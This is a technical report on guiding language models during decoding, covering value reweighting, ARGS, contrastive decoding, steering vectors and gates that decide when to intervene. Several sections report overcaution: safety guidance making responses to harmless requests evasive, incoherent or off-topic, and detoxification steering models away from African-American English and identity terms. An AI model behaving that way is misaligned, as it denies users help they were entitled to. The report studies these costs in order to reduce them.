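# When to guide a language model during decoding and when to let its own output stand

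## How guidance enters text generation

Large language models write text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers usually shape what a model writes by training it further, which changes its parameters. Guidance works without changing the parameters, during decoding, the stage at which the model's probabilities become text. An outside signal changes those probabilities, or the internal activations that produce them, as the model writes, usually to make the response safer or closer to what people prefer. In this report, the base model is the model being guided, even if it has already had alignment training, and the guide is the source of the signal.

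Most methods apply the guide at every step (always-on guidance). Methods from 2025 and 2026 increasingly add a gate, a rule that determines at each step whether to apply the guide or use the base model's own distribution unchanged.

### One decoding step

At each decoding step, the model takes in the prefix (the prompt plus all the text generated so far). Its layers turn the prefix into a vector of activations, and a final matrix turns that vector into one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum gives each token's probability of coming next. These probabilities make up the next-token distribution, and a decoding rule uses them to pick a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the prefix, and the model computes a new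 distribution from the longer text.

Each decoding step depends only on the prefix, so changing one token affects everything after it. Suppose a user asks, "Can I take two blood-pressure pills today, since I forgot yesterday's?" After an opening "Yes", the likely continuations explain why doubling up is fine, while after "No" they explain why it is not. The probability of a whole response is the product of each token's probability given all the earlier tokens, so replacing the first token changes every later factor. Guidance can therefore produce a different answer by changing only that token.

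### Where a guide can act

Guidance enters most directly through the next-token probabilities, just before the decoder picks a token. A value model, a second network trained to estimate how well a partial response will turn out, scores the candidate tokens. The decoder then raises the probabilities of the high-scoring tokens and lowers the others.

A small model with alignment training can also supply tokens directly. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, describe a method called Nudging, in which the small aligned model's token replaces a larger base model's token at selected steps. The base model then continues from the altered prefix. This requires no scoring, but the inserted token reflects only the small model's training.

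Other methods take their signal from the difference between two distributions. Classifier-free guidance, which Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, brought over from image generation, runs the same model with the prompt and without it, and extrapolates along the difference:

log q(v) = log π(v | text) + γ · [log π(v | prompt, text) − log π(v | text)]

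Here v is a candidate token, π is the model's own distribution, and q is the guided distribution before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. At γ = 1, the formula returns the ordinary prompted model. Values above 1 further favour tokens that the prompt makes more likely. With γ = 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, at almost double the computation. On arithmetic problems with written-out reasoning, small increases in γ improved results, but large ones made them worse. Using a "negative prompt" that describes something unwanted in the formula's unprompted term steers the output away from it. Contrastive decoding applies a similar subtraction to two models, favouring tokens that a large model considers much more likely than a weaker one does.

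A steering vector acts earlier, on the model's activations. Researchers often obtain one by averaging the activations over each of two contrasting sets of texts, such as refusals and compliant answers, and subtracting one average from the other. During decoding, they multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at one or more layers. The remaining layers then transform the addition, so its effect on any token is hard to predict.

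### The value-guidance formula

Value reweighting has the clearest mathematics. Write s for the prefix and v for a candidate next token. The value function V(s, v) is the expected final score of the response if v comes next and the base model writes all the rest. With a score of 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for an unacceptable one, V is simply the probability that the response will end up acceptable. The guided distribution is

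q(v | s) = π(v | s) · exp(λ · V(s, v)) / Z

where π is the base model's distribution, λ is the strength of the guidance, and Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one.

The exponential follows from a trade-off. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, considered every possible next-token distribution q, credited it with the expected value it gains over the base model, and charged it for moving away:

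J(q) = λ · [expected V under q − expected V under π] − KL(q ‖ π)

The last term is the KL divergence, the sum over tokens of q(v) · log(q(v)/π(v)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows quickly when q puts weight on tokens that π makes unlikely. This penalty protects qualities the score leaves out, such as fluency. Mudgal and colleagues proved that the formula above is the unique distribution that maximises J. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) divides the same objective by λ, giving the expected value minus 1/λ times the KL divergence. In both forms, λ = 0 gives back the base model.

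Take the pill question at its first token and suppose, with invented numbers, that only three candidates matter.

| Next token | Base probability | Value | Guided, λ = 2 | Guided, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.004 |
| "It" (as in "It depends") | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| "No" | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

At λ = 2, the formula multiplies 0.60 by e^0.4, 0.30 by e^1.4 and 0.10 by e^1.8, which gives 0.895, 1.217 and 0.605. Dividing each by their sum, 2.717, gives the fourth column. Expected value rises from 0.42 to 0.58 and the KL divergence is 0.16, so J is 2 × 0.16 − 0.16 = 0.16. Forcing "No" would raise expected value by 0.48, which adds 0.96 to J, but the KL divergence would be ln 10, about 2.30. J would then be −1.34, lower than with the partial shift.

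At a later step in the same response, the text reads "take your next" and the candidates are "dose", "pill" and "tablet", each with a true value of 0.9. All three get the same factor, exp(0.9λ), which cancels when dividing by Z, so the guided distribution equals the base distribution at any strength. An exact value function would therefore need no gate to protect the wording here, but real value functions are estimates. If the estimates were 0.8 for "pill" and 1.0 for "tablet", guidance at λ = 10 would multiply the odds of "tablet" against "pill" by e², about 7.4, even though both have the same true value.

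Always-on guidance also conflicts with the definition of V, which assumes that the base model writes everything after v. That assumption is true for a single intervention but false when guidance continues at the next step. Mudgal and colleagues note that their stepwise objective is more restrictive than the whole-response objective used in standard reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Two always-on methods

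Mudgal and colleagues apply the formula in a method they call controlled decoding. They trained a "prefix scorer" to approximate V without changing the base model, a small version of Google's PaLM 2. One way to train the scorer is to have the base model complete many responses, then fit the prediction at every prefix to the final score of that response. Their own variant, CD-Q, fits each prediction to the average prediction one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities, so only completed responses need a true score. The trained scorer then rates the candidate tokens at each decoding step.

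When the reward was response length, which is easy to measure without error, stepwise guidance gained more reward for a given KL divergence than the preference-training methods it was compared with. It offered little improvement for helpfulness and harmlessness. The scorer did much better on those goals when Mudgal and colleagues used it to choose among several sampled blocks of tokens. Noise in the scorer may partly explain the weak stepwise result. On held-out pairs of responses, the scorer agreed with the human preference about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied its training scores.

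*ARGS* (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search; Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses an ordinary reward model instead of a value function. At each step, it appends each of the k most probable tokens to the prefix and runs the reward model on each result. A candidate's score is the language model's output for that token plus w times the reward. The greedy version picks the token with the highest score, and the sampled version draws a token with probability proportional to its exponentiated score. If the language model's output is a logit, as *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes it, sampling at temperature 1 is the value-guidance formula restricted to those k tokens, with the reward in place of V and w in place of λ. Using the reward in place of V is the weak point, as Hu and colleagues argue, because the reward model was trained to score whole responses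 and here has to score fragments.

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on a LLaMA-7B model that they had fine-tuned on preferred responses from a public set of helpful and harmless dialogues. With a reward weight of w = 1.5 and k = 10 candidate tokens per step, average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding. The same reward model guided decoding and scored the results, which favors ARGS, but GPT-4 also rated the guided response as better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons. Average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell, and responses were also less coherent with the prompt at high weights. Each new token requires one pass of the language model and k passes of the reward model. ARGS has remained a standard comparison. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* used it in June 2026 as its token-level baseline, with 25 candidates per step.

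### How many steps need guiding

Both methods run the guide at every step, which takes extra computation and can spoil responses that were already fine. If most steps do not need guidance, skipping it at those steps is attractive. The best-known evidence that most steps do not need it comes from comparing models before and after alignment training.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had an aligned model answer 1,000 prompts with greedy decoding. At every position, they gave the same prefix to the untuned model it was built from and checked how that model ranked the aligned model's token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. The shifted share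 is slightly above the 5% to 7% that the paper gives for its three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Shifted tokens mostly concerned style and caution, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry", while factual content was mostly at unshifted positions. The differences between the models shrank as the response went on.

These shares are easy to overinterpret. In a 200-token answer, a 22.3% share means the two models' first choices differ at about 45 places. The aligned model also wrote every prefix, so the comparison shows how the untuned model would continue a response that was already going well, which it might never have produced on its own.

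Alignment can change only a few tokens and still make more than shallow changes. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) adjusted only the final matrix of untuned Llama-2 models, which turns activations into logits, to imitate the aligned versions. This recovered all of the gain from alignment on their safety and toxicity tests, but on average only 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. In one math problem, the model with the adjusted matrix followed the aligned model's layout but answered $894, one digit away from the aligned model's correct answer of $694.

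Lin and colleagues' models are now three years old, and later studies mostly agree on the scale of the shifts, with some qualifications. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated their ranking method on models trained for reasoning and mathematics. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted. Reinforcement learning moved the distribution less. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, found a less sparse pattern when they compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with 1.5-billion-parameter models that had no reasoning training. The share of positions with different first choices dropped to about 0.2 early in the response, then rose to around 0.3 and stayed there. The difference in size complicates this comparison but probably doesn't invalidate it, since a 1.5-billion-parameter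 model with reasoning training stayed close to the large one throughout.

The most detailed recent study concerns reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so it bears on alignment only by analogy. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained this way, using the trained models' own answers to the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. At each position, it measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, between the original and trained models' next-token distributions. The divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions for a conservative training recipe called SimpleRL and at more than 83% for a looser one called DAPO. Even where the distributions diverged, the trained model's first choice was among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning of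 the same model changed far more positions, so not all post-training has such sparse effects.

Meng and colleagues went beyond the earlier counts and tested whether the few divergent positions matter. They let the untrained model write, and drew a token from the trained model only where the divergence exceeded a threshold. With SimpleRL, substituting about 38 tokens per response, 3.86% of the total, raised accuracy from 8.23% to above 25%, level with the trained model. DAPO's larger gain, from 8.23% to above 44%, required about 280 tokens, or 7.8%. In the reverse swap, putting about 29 tokens from the untrained model into SimpleRL's responses lowered accuracy from 25.52% to below 8.3%, although most of those tokens looked reasonable in context.

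The experiment gives a reason to guide selectively, but it also shows the risk of guiding carelessly, since a few dozen plausible-looking tokens were enough to ruin a response. Choosing positions by the base model's uncertainty would have missed some that training altered, because DAPO changed some predictions the base model had been confident about.

### The gate as a variable

Meng and colleagues' switching rule is already a gate: a variable that equals 1 where the other model supplies the token and 0 everywhere else. Hu and colleagues put the same kind of variable into value guidance. In one line, with g(s) equal to 0 or 1, their rule is

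q(v | s) = π(v | s) · exp(g(s) · λ · V(s, v)) / Z

When g(s) = 1, this is the full value-guidance formula, and the strength λ controls how far guidance moves the distribution at that step. When g(s) = 0, the exponential equals one for every token, so the base model's distribution is unchanged. Always-on guidance sets g(s) = 1 for every prefix. The intervention rate is the share of generated tokens with g(s) = 1.

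Meng and colleagues had to run both models at every position to compute their switch, which suits an experiment but saves no computation. A gate meant to reduce the guide's computation needs a signal that takes less work to compute. It must also be computed from the prefix alone, because the rest of the response has not been generated yet.

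## What guiding every token costs

Guiding every token takes a lot of computation and can make responses worse. Hu and colleagues estimate that always-on guidance takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary decoding when there are ten candidates per step and the value model is as large as the base model. Damage to the text is harder to measure than computation because it has several causes. Guidance can produce prefixes that the base model continues badly, and it often relies on noisy scores of unfinished text. Those scores may not reflect fluency, style or usefulness. Guidance meant to prevent harm can also make the model evasive or unhelpful on harmless requests.

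### Prefixes the base model handles badly

A poorly chosen token affects the rest of the response even if the guide never acts again, and the risk grows with the number of guided steps. If each guided step has a 1% chance of inserting a token that derails the answer, the chance of at least one such token in a 200-token response is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Drift from the base model also adds up, since the KL divergence for a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each step.

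Meng and colleagues' reverse swap comes closest to isolating this effect. In it, a few dozen inserted tokens wiped out a trained model's gain in accuracy. Those tokens came from a weaker model, at positions where the two models disagreed strongly, so an average guided token should do less harm.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) used steering vectors, applied throughout each response, to push a model toward various personas. Automated evaluators scored the answers at coefficients from 1 to 20. Coherence and relevance fell sharply as the coefficient rose, approaching zero at the top of the range. Some of that loss probably comes from the model continuing its own increasingly strange text, and some from the vector directly distorting each new prediction. Switching the vector off partway through a response would help separate the two, because any remaining incoherence would have to come from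 the text already written.

### Noisy scores of unfinished text

Scoring a partial response requires anticipating the rest of it. Hu and colleagues compared several guides that do this, applying each at every token. They used two small pretrained models, with 100 harmful instructions from HEx-PHI and 100 ordinary requests from AlpacaEval as prompts. A separate reward model rated the responses, with higher scores being better.

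| Model and test | No guide | ARGS | Transfer Q* | Value model, each prediction fitted to the final reward | Value model, average prediction fitted to the final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, HEx-PHI | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AlpacaEval | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, HEx-PHI | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AlpacaEval | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

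ARGS scores partial responses with a reward model meant for complete ones, while Transfer Q* looks several tokens ahead before scoring. On Qwen3-1.7B, ARGS gained about 3 points on harmful instructions but lost more than 11 on ordinary requests. A better value model guided as many tokens as ARGS and improved both scores. The number of guided tokens therefore can't be the only reason for ARGS's loss on ordinary requests, and the quality of the score also matters.

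The two value models differ only in their training objective. One is trained to predict the response's final reward at every prefix. The other is trained to match that reward only with the average of its predictions over the response, so individual predictions can differ. To test whether those differences were meaningful, Hu and colleagues inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple." halfway through ordinary responses. On one test set, the model trained on the average scored the inserted words 4.80 standard deviations below the surrounding text, compared with 1.28 for the other model. When the phrase came at the start, the gap was 2.09 for the model trained on the average and 5.23 for the other. Fitting every prediction to the same reward had apparently produced a model that reacted to the opening and then barely changed its estimate.

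Detecting gibberish is easier than predicting how a response will end, and matching an average does not guarantee that each prediction equals the true value function. The comparison with ARGS and Transfer Q* isn't entirely fair either, because both value models learned from the scores of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, whereas the two older methods used smaller reward models matched to the base model's size. The judge also belongs to the same family as the reward model that supplied the training scores, so the two may share some preferences. Hu and colleagues repeated some of their later experiments with GPT-4o as the judge and found the same relative trends.

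The value-guidance formula shows how noise shifts the output away from the base model even when the noise favours no particular outcome. At low strength, one step raises the expected value by about λ · Var(V), where Var(V) is the variance of the value across candidate tokens, weighted by their base probabilities. The KL divergence at that step is about ½ · λ² · Var(V). In the pill example, the variance is 0.076, so both approximations give 0.15 at λ = 2. The exact figure for each is 0.16.

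When two tokens are equally good and only their estimated scores differ, as with "pill" and "tablet", guidance gains nothing but still adds divergence equal to half of λ² times the variance of the errors. If the two tokens are equally likely and scored at 0.8 and 1.0, that variance is 0.01, so guidance at λ = 2 adds 0.02. Two hundred such steps would add about 4, which is 25 times the divergence that improved the first token, without improving the answer. A real response would diverge less, since many steps have one dominant candidate.

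Guiding every token can hurt output quality even with a good value model. When Hu and colleagues guided every token with their own value model, raising the guidance strength sometimes made AlpacaEval scores much worse for both the 1.7B and 4B versions of Qwen3. Guiding fewer tokens let them use higher strengths.

### Qualities missing from the score

Guiding with an accurate score can still make responses worse if the score measures only part of what makes a response good. A toxicity classifier doesn't measure whether a response stays on topic. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. Two of them guide decoding: PPLM adjusts the model's activations using a toxicity classifier, and GeDi combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller language model trained on nontoxic text.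 Crowdworkers compared each method's 30-token continuations of tweets with those of unguided GPT-2. Both methods made the text less toxic but also less fluent, and more than 80% of the crowdworkers found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the topic.

Guidance worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Xu and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on nontoxic tweets in what the paper calls White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 on tweets mentioning minority identities. Unguided GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English, and strong GeDi guidance raised that ratio to almost 400. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the guides' training data, in which annotators had disproportionately labelled identity terms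 and African-American English as toxic, so the guides learned to associate both with toxicity.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar pattern in a 1.4-billion-parameter model, although their evidence comes mainly from filtering the training data. Strong filtering worsened predictions for every group of texts, but more for text about women than about men, and more for African-American English than for White-Aligned English. They also tested a filter at decoding time, which sampled several continuations and kept the least toxic. This raised the loss (the average negative log-probability per token) by only 0.09 to 0.13, with little difference between groups.

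Welbl and colleagues warn that those small increases in loss are not evidence that the filter is fair. If a filter accepts every document with probability at least ε, each document keeps at least ε times its original probability. For a document of n tokens, the loss per token can therefore rise by at most −ln(ε)/n. With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the limit is 0.046, even if the filter rejects 99% of acceptable texts about one group. Guidance at every token has no such limit because it can lower the probability of each token.

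After strong detoxification, human raters judged that most of the continuations the automatic classifier still rated as very likely toxic were not toxic. In one heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the continuations with high toxicity scores contained the word "gay". Further guidance against that classifier would therefore have mostly steered the model away from text the classifier had misjudged.

The two 2021 studies differ on how much detoxification harms the writing. Welbl and colleagues' raters found differences of at most 4% in grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt. Xu and colleagues asked raters to choose between two continuations, which can reveal small differences that separate ratings miss. They also tested GeDi, which Welbl and colleagues did not, and it did particularly badly.

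Later work reduced the loss of fluency considerably. In *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a short set of artificial prompt tokens that makes a model write toxic text, then steered generation away from what that version would write. They sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 nontoxic prompts. With unguided GPT-2 large, 52.0% of prompts produced at least one toxic continuation, and the text had a perplexity of 25.45 under a larger GPT-2 model. Their method, DetoxiGen, lowered that share to 11.5% and raised perplexity only to 27.54. GeDi's figures were 21.7% and 60.03.

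This result shows that always-on guidance need not make text much less fluent, but the loss of fluency may still be greater for some groups than for others. Niu and colleagues report only averages over all prompts, with no breakdown by dialect or identity, and a low average perplexity could easily hide a much larger loss for a small group. They also trained their toxic guide on the Jigsaw collection of annotated comments, the dataset Xu and colleagues used when they found the bias.

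### Harmless requests

Safety guidance has nothing to improve when the base model's response is already safe. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, measured what happens to such responses in a pilot study of contrastive decoding. Their base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already has alignment training. The guide was an "uncensored" version of the same model with a prompt designed to produce unsafe text. At every step, they calculated

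guided logit = base logit − α · guide logit

As α rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful responses fell from 12.28% to 6.55%. Over the same range, a language-model judge's quality score for responses that needed no intervention fell from 64.5 to almost zero.

That is a terrible trade-off, but much of it may come from this particular formula. If the base model and the guide both make one token 600 times as likely as another, subtracting α times the guide's logits raises that ratio to the power 1 − α. At α = 0.5, the first token is only about 24 times as likely as the second, and at α = 1 the two are equally likely. Full-strength guidance therefore cancels whatever the two models agree on, including ordinary grammar. Some of the apparent safety gain could also come from text too garbled to be harmful.

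Niu and colleagues' formula avoids this. They take the difference between the base probability and the toxic guide's probability, multiply it by α, and add the result to the base probability. When the two probabilities are equal, the base probability doesn't change, whatever the value of α. They also consider only tokens that are reasonably likely under the base model. Both methods guide every token by contrast with an unwanted model, but the other method reduced quality to almost nothing, while theirs raised perplexity by about 8%. The size of this gap means little because the measures and tasks differ, but the difference between the formulas is a good reason to expect a gap.

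How often the guide acts still matters. Hu, Huang and colleagues preserved much more quality when they applied the same full-strength subtraction only after a safety check flagged the text. They also tried ARGS at every token, using their safety classifier for the reward. At the highest strength they tested, quality was 53.12, far better than with contrastive decoding. But this fairly gentle guidance achieved very little, and 11.59% of responses were still harmful.

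The CARE pilot did not count refusals, so a lower quality score could reflect a refusal, excessive warnings or incoherence. Incoherence seems the most likely explanation near α = 1. The human ratings from Xu and colleagues are more direct evidence of avoidance. Guided models tended to change the subject when continuing tweets in African-American English, and raters preferred GeDi's continuations for topicality only half as often on those prompts as on White-Aligned English ones. Neither study shows how often always-on guidance turns a harmless request into a refusal.

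### Alignment against helpfulness as strength rises

The experiments on toxicity and contrastive decoding show that the drawbacks of guidance grow with its strength, but they give no way to predict how fast. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derive a prediction for steering vectors. They define alignment, B, as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so B runs from −1 to 1. They define helpfulness as the probability of correctly answering a question unrelated to the steered behaviour.

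Their theory makes three assumptions about what a vector of strength r does to the model's final activations:

- The activations move by a distance proportional to r.
- This movement raises the logit of every aligned answer relative to every misaligned one, by at least a fixed margin per unit of distance.
- On unrelated questions, the direction of movement is random with respect to the likely answers, so it adds noise to their logits.

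Under the first two assumptions, steering multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least e^(kr), where k combines the distance and the margin. Written in terms of B, with B₀ as the value before steering, this becomes

B(r) ≥ tanh(kr/2 + arctanh B₀)

If B₀ = −0.5, the model gives an aligned answer 25% of the time. Setting kr = 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4 and raises B to at least 0.42. The bound increases almost linearly through the middle of its range and levels off near 1.

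Helpfulness behaves differently because random noise helps some wrong answers and hurts others. Exponentiating the logits makes the gains slightly larger than the losses, so the total weight of the wrong answers grows with r². Wolf and colleagues' bound has the form

P(correct) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · a · (1 + c·r²)]

where P₀ is the original probability of a correct answer, c depends on the size of the noise, and a is a constant below 1 that makes the bound looser. The bound holds with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely tokens considered, so for ten tokens it holds 80% of the time. Near r = 0, halving the strength halves the alignment gain but cuts the loss of helpfulness to a quarter. Gentle steering should therefore be a good bargain on average, although an individual question may do better or worse.

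Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B and its chat version. They steered the pretrained model toward harmless and non-racist answers and the chat model toward harmful and racist ones, then gave both models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as international law and medical genetics. Curves of the predicted shape fitted both alignment and helpfulness. A strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of B while leaving most of the helpfulness intact. The theory predicted the size of the alignment gain less well. The slope that fitted the alignment curves was 0.5 to 3, whereas measurements of the activations had suggested 0.1 to 0.4. This gap is consistent with a lower bound, but it means that the margin can't be used to choose a strength in advance.

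The basic theorems cover answers one token long. Wolf and colleagues extend them to longer answers by applying the same conditions at every step, so small losses accumulate. If a correct program requires 50 particular tokens and steering reduces the probability of each by 1%, the chance of writing the whole program falls by about 40%.

Later measurements support the predicted alignment gain only at low strength. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, expression of the desired trait rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones, and then fell for most personas, whereas Wolf and colleagues' bound never falls as strength increases. Their proof depends on activations moving in proportion to strength, which they confirmed only for small coefficients. Incoherent text may also contribute to the measured fall, since a judge is unlikely to find much of any trait in it.

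*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) suggests how the two results can fit together. It analyses a simplified language model in which every token belongs to exactly one concept. As steering gets stronger, the combined probability of the target concept's tokens follows an S-shaped curve, much like Wolf and colleagues' bound. Most individual tokens, however, become more likely and then less likely, until a few tokens strongly associated with the target take nearly all the probability. The model could therefore use more and more words related to the target concept while its writing became repetitive. Real concepts do not divide the vocabulary this cleanly, but the paper reports that experiments on eleven language models support its predictions.

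The assumption of a fixed margin fails for some concepts. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) covers 24 pairs of contrasting concepts and finds that steering works better when the model's output layer can separate the pair linearly. Some concepts are present in the activations, but the output layer cannot separate them linearly, and steering vectors made by subtracting averages have no effect on them. In Wolf and colleagues' terms, k is then close to zero, so stronger steering adds noise without improving alignment.

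The quadratic loss of helpfulness has less independent support. The persona experiments found a steady decline in coherence, but their lowest coefficient was 1, so they did not test the region near zero that is supposed to be safe. Niu and colleagues' results suggest a different rate of loss for guidance that changes probabilities instead of activations. With GPT-2 large, perplexity rose by roughly equal amounts from α = 1 to α = 4, then more slowly. Toxicity stopped improving at about α = 5, but perplexity kept rising, from 26.65 at α = 5 to 29.59 at α = 9. Wolf and colleagues' theory does not cover this kind of guidance, so the result does not refute it, but we cannot assume that weak guidance does almost no harm with every method.

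The best strength also depends on the text. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' analysis, the strength at which a token's probability peaks changes with the context, so a setting that works well for one prefix can be too strong for another. They conclude that strength should adapt to the prompt.

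## Guide or stand aside as a decision problem

If the right guidance strength depends on the text, it may be zero at some prefixes. Finding those prefixes requires comparing the gain from guidance with its drawbacks at each decoding step. The value-guidance formula gives an exact expression for the gain. The drawbacks, which are the only reason to have a gate, are harder to quantify.

### The choice at one step

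Hu and colleagues treat text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a sequence of decisions. The state is the prefix, an action is a choice of next token, and the next state is the prefix with that token added.

A gate makes a simpler choice in the same state. It can guide, so that the next token comes from the guided distribution q, or stand aside, so that it comes from the base distribution π. To compare the two, we can use the value-guidance objective in the form divided by λ, which puts the payoff in units of the final score:

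payoff(q) = E_q[V] − (1/λ) · KL(q ‖ π)

Here E_q[V] is the average value of the next token under q. Standing aside means setting q = π, so the KL term is zero and the payoff is E_π[V], the average value of the next token under the base model.

### The gain from guiding one token

The following derivation is this report's own, although each step is standard. The guided distribution is q(v) = π(v) · exp(λV) / Z, so log(q/π) = λV − log Z. Averaging both sides under q gives KL(q ‖ π) = λ · E_q[V] − log Z. When we put this into the payoff, the two E_q[V] terms cancel and only (1/λ) · log Z remains. Since Z is the average of exp(λV) under the base model, the gain over standing aside is

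gain(s) = (1/λ) · log E_π[exp(λV)] − E_π[V]

In the pill example at λ = 2, Z was 2.717 and the base model's expected value was 0.42. Half the logarithm of 2.717 is 0.50, so the gain is 0.08.

By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the gain is never negative. It is zero only when every token the base model might write has the same value. For small λ, the gain is close to (λ/2) · Var(V), where the base probabilities again weight the variance. This approximation gives 0.076 for the pill question.

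The gain therefore depends on how much the values of the likely tokens differ. Entropy instead measures how evenly the base model spreads its probability. Three invented states, each with two candidate tokens, show how poorly entropy can predict the gain.

| State | Base probabilities | Values | Entropy (nats) | Gain, λ = 1 | Gain, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good synonyms | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
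| Small chance of a bad token | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.012 | 0.035 |
| Probably a bad token | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.019 | 0.46 |

The base model is maximally uncertain between the synonyms, where guidance has no value, and confident in the other two states, where guidance helps. A gate that guided only at high entropy would therefore make the wrong choice in all three states. How often such states occur in real text is an empirical question, and high entropy may still correlate with high gain from guidance on average.

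The last two rows have the same entropy and the same variance of V, so the small-λ approximation gives a gain of 0.015 for both. At high strength, their gains differ by a factor of 13. As λ grows, the gain approaches the difference between the best available value and the base model's average. This difference is 0.04 when the good token is already likely and 0.76 when it is not. These figures also assume that the decoder samples. Greedy decoding would never take the 5% token, so the middle state would need no guidance.

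### What justifies standing aside

Since the gain is never negative, a gate can't improve on guiding this step unless guidance has drawbacks that the payoff leaves out. If c(s) is the total size of those drawbacks in units of the final score, the rule is to guide when gain(s) > c(s).

The simplest of these drawbacks is the extra computation. A gate that skips guidance to save computation has to estimate the gain from guiding with a signal that is faster to compute, since calculating the gain exactly would require scoring every likely candidate.

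Errors in V give a reason to stand aside even when computation is free. Suppose the guide uses an estimate equal to V plus an error, and the errors are uncorrelated with the true values. At low strength, the gain actually obtained is about

(λ/2) · [Var(V) − Var(error)]

Guidance then helps only where the true values differ more than the errors do. If the synonyms are scored at 0.8 and 1.0 instead of 0.9 each, guidance at λ = 1 loses 0.005. Three such steps lose more than the 0.012 gained by guiding the state with a small chance of a bad token. Guiding at every step with a mediocre value model can therefore do net harm, even if it helps at every important step.

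Damage to qualities missing from V is harder to estimate. The KL term already covers some of it, so c(s) should include only the remainder, or the gate will count the same harm twice. For example, if a guide tends to suppress a dialect, c(s) is high wherever the user writes in that dialect, even where the KL term is small.

Changing the objective can also produce a gate. Einbinder and colleagues describe a version whose target is the distribution closest to the base model among those with an average value at or above a floor. The guidance strength λ is recalculated at every step, and it is zero when the base model already meets the floor. With a floor of 0.87, λ is zero for the synonyms, about 0.4 for the state with a small chance of a bad token, and about 7.7 for the state where a bad token is likely.

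This rule depends on the average level of V, whereas the gain depends on differences between tokens. If every candidate has a value of 0.1, the expected outcome is very poor whichever token is chosen, so the floor cannot be met and the gain is zero.

Sometimes guidance is limited to a share of the tokens, such as at most 10%. It is then best to guide the steps with the largest gains. A gate can make the same choices as one that ranks all the steps in hindsight if it uses the smallest gain that fits within the limit as a threshold at every step. This threshold has to come from earlier responses, because nobody knows the later gains while the text is still being written.

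### Unnecessary and missed interventions

Gains are measured at single steps, but users see whole responses, so the gate's errors are defined over whole responses. An unnecessary intervention is guidance applied to a response that would have been acceptable without it. A missed intervention is guidance withheld from a response that turns out to be unacceptable. If the gate triggers guidance and the response is still unacceptable, the guide or its timing failed, and the case counts as neither kind of error.

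Unnecessary interventions are hard to count because guidance replaces the response that would have shown it was unnecessary. To count them, Einbinder and colleagues have the base model write without guidance, keep the safe responses, and check whether the gate would have fired at any point in them. They also prove a bound on how often this would happen.

How readily a gate should fire depends on the relative cost of the two errors. Let u be the cost of an unnecessary intervention, m the cost of an unacceptable response, and r the chance that guidance repairs one. Guiding is worthwhile when the probability of an unacceptable response exceeds

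u / (u + r·m)

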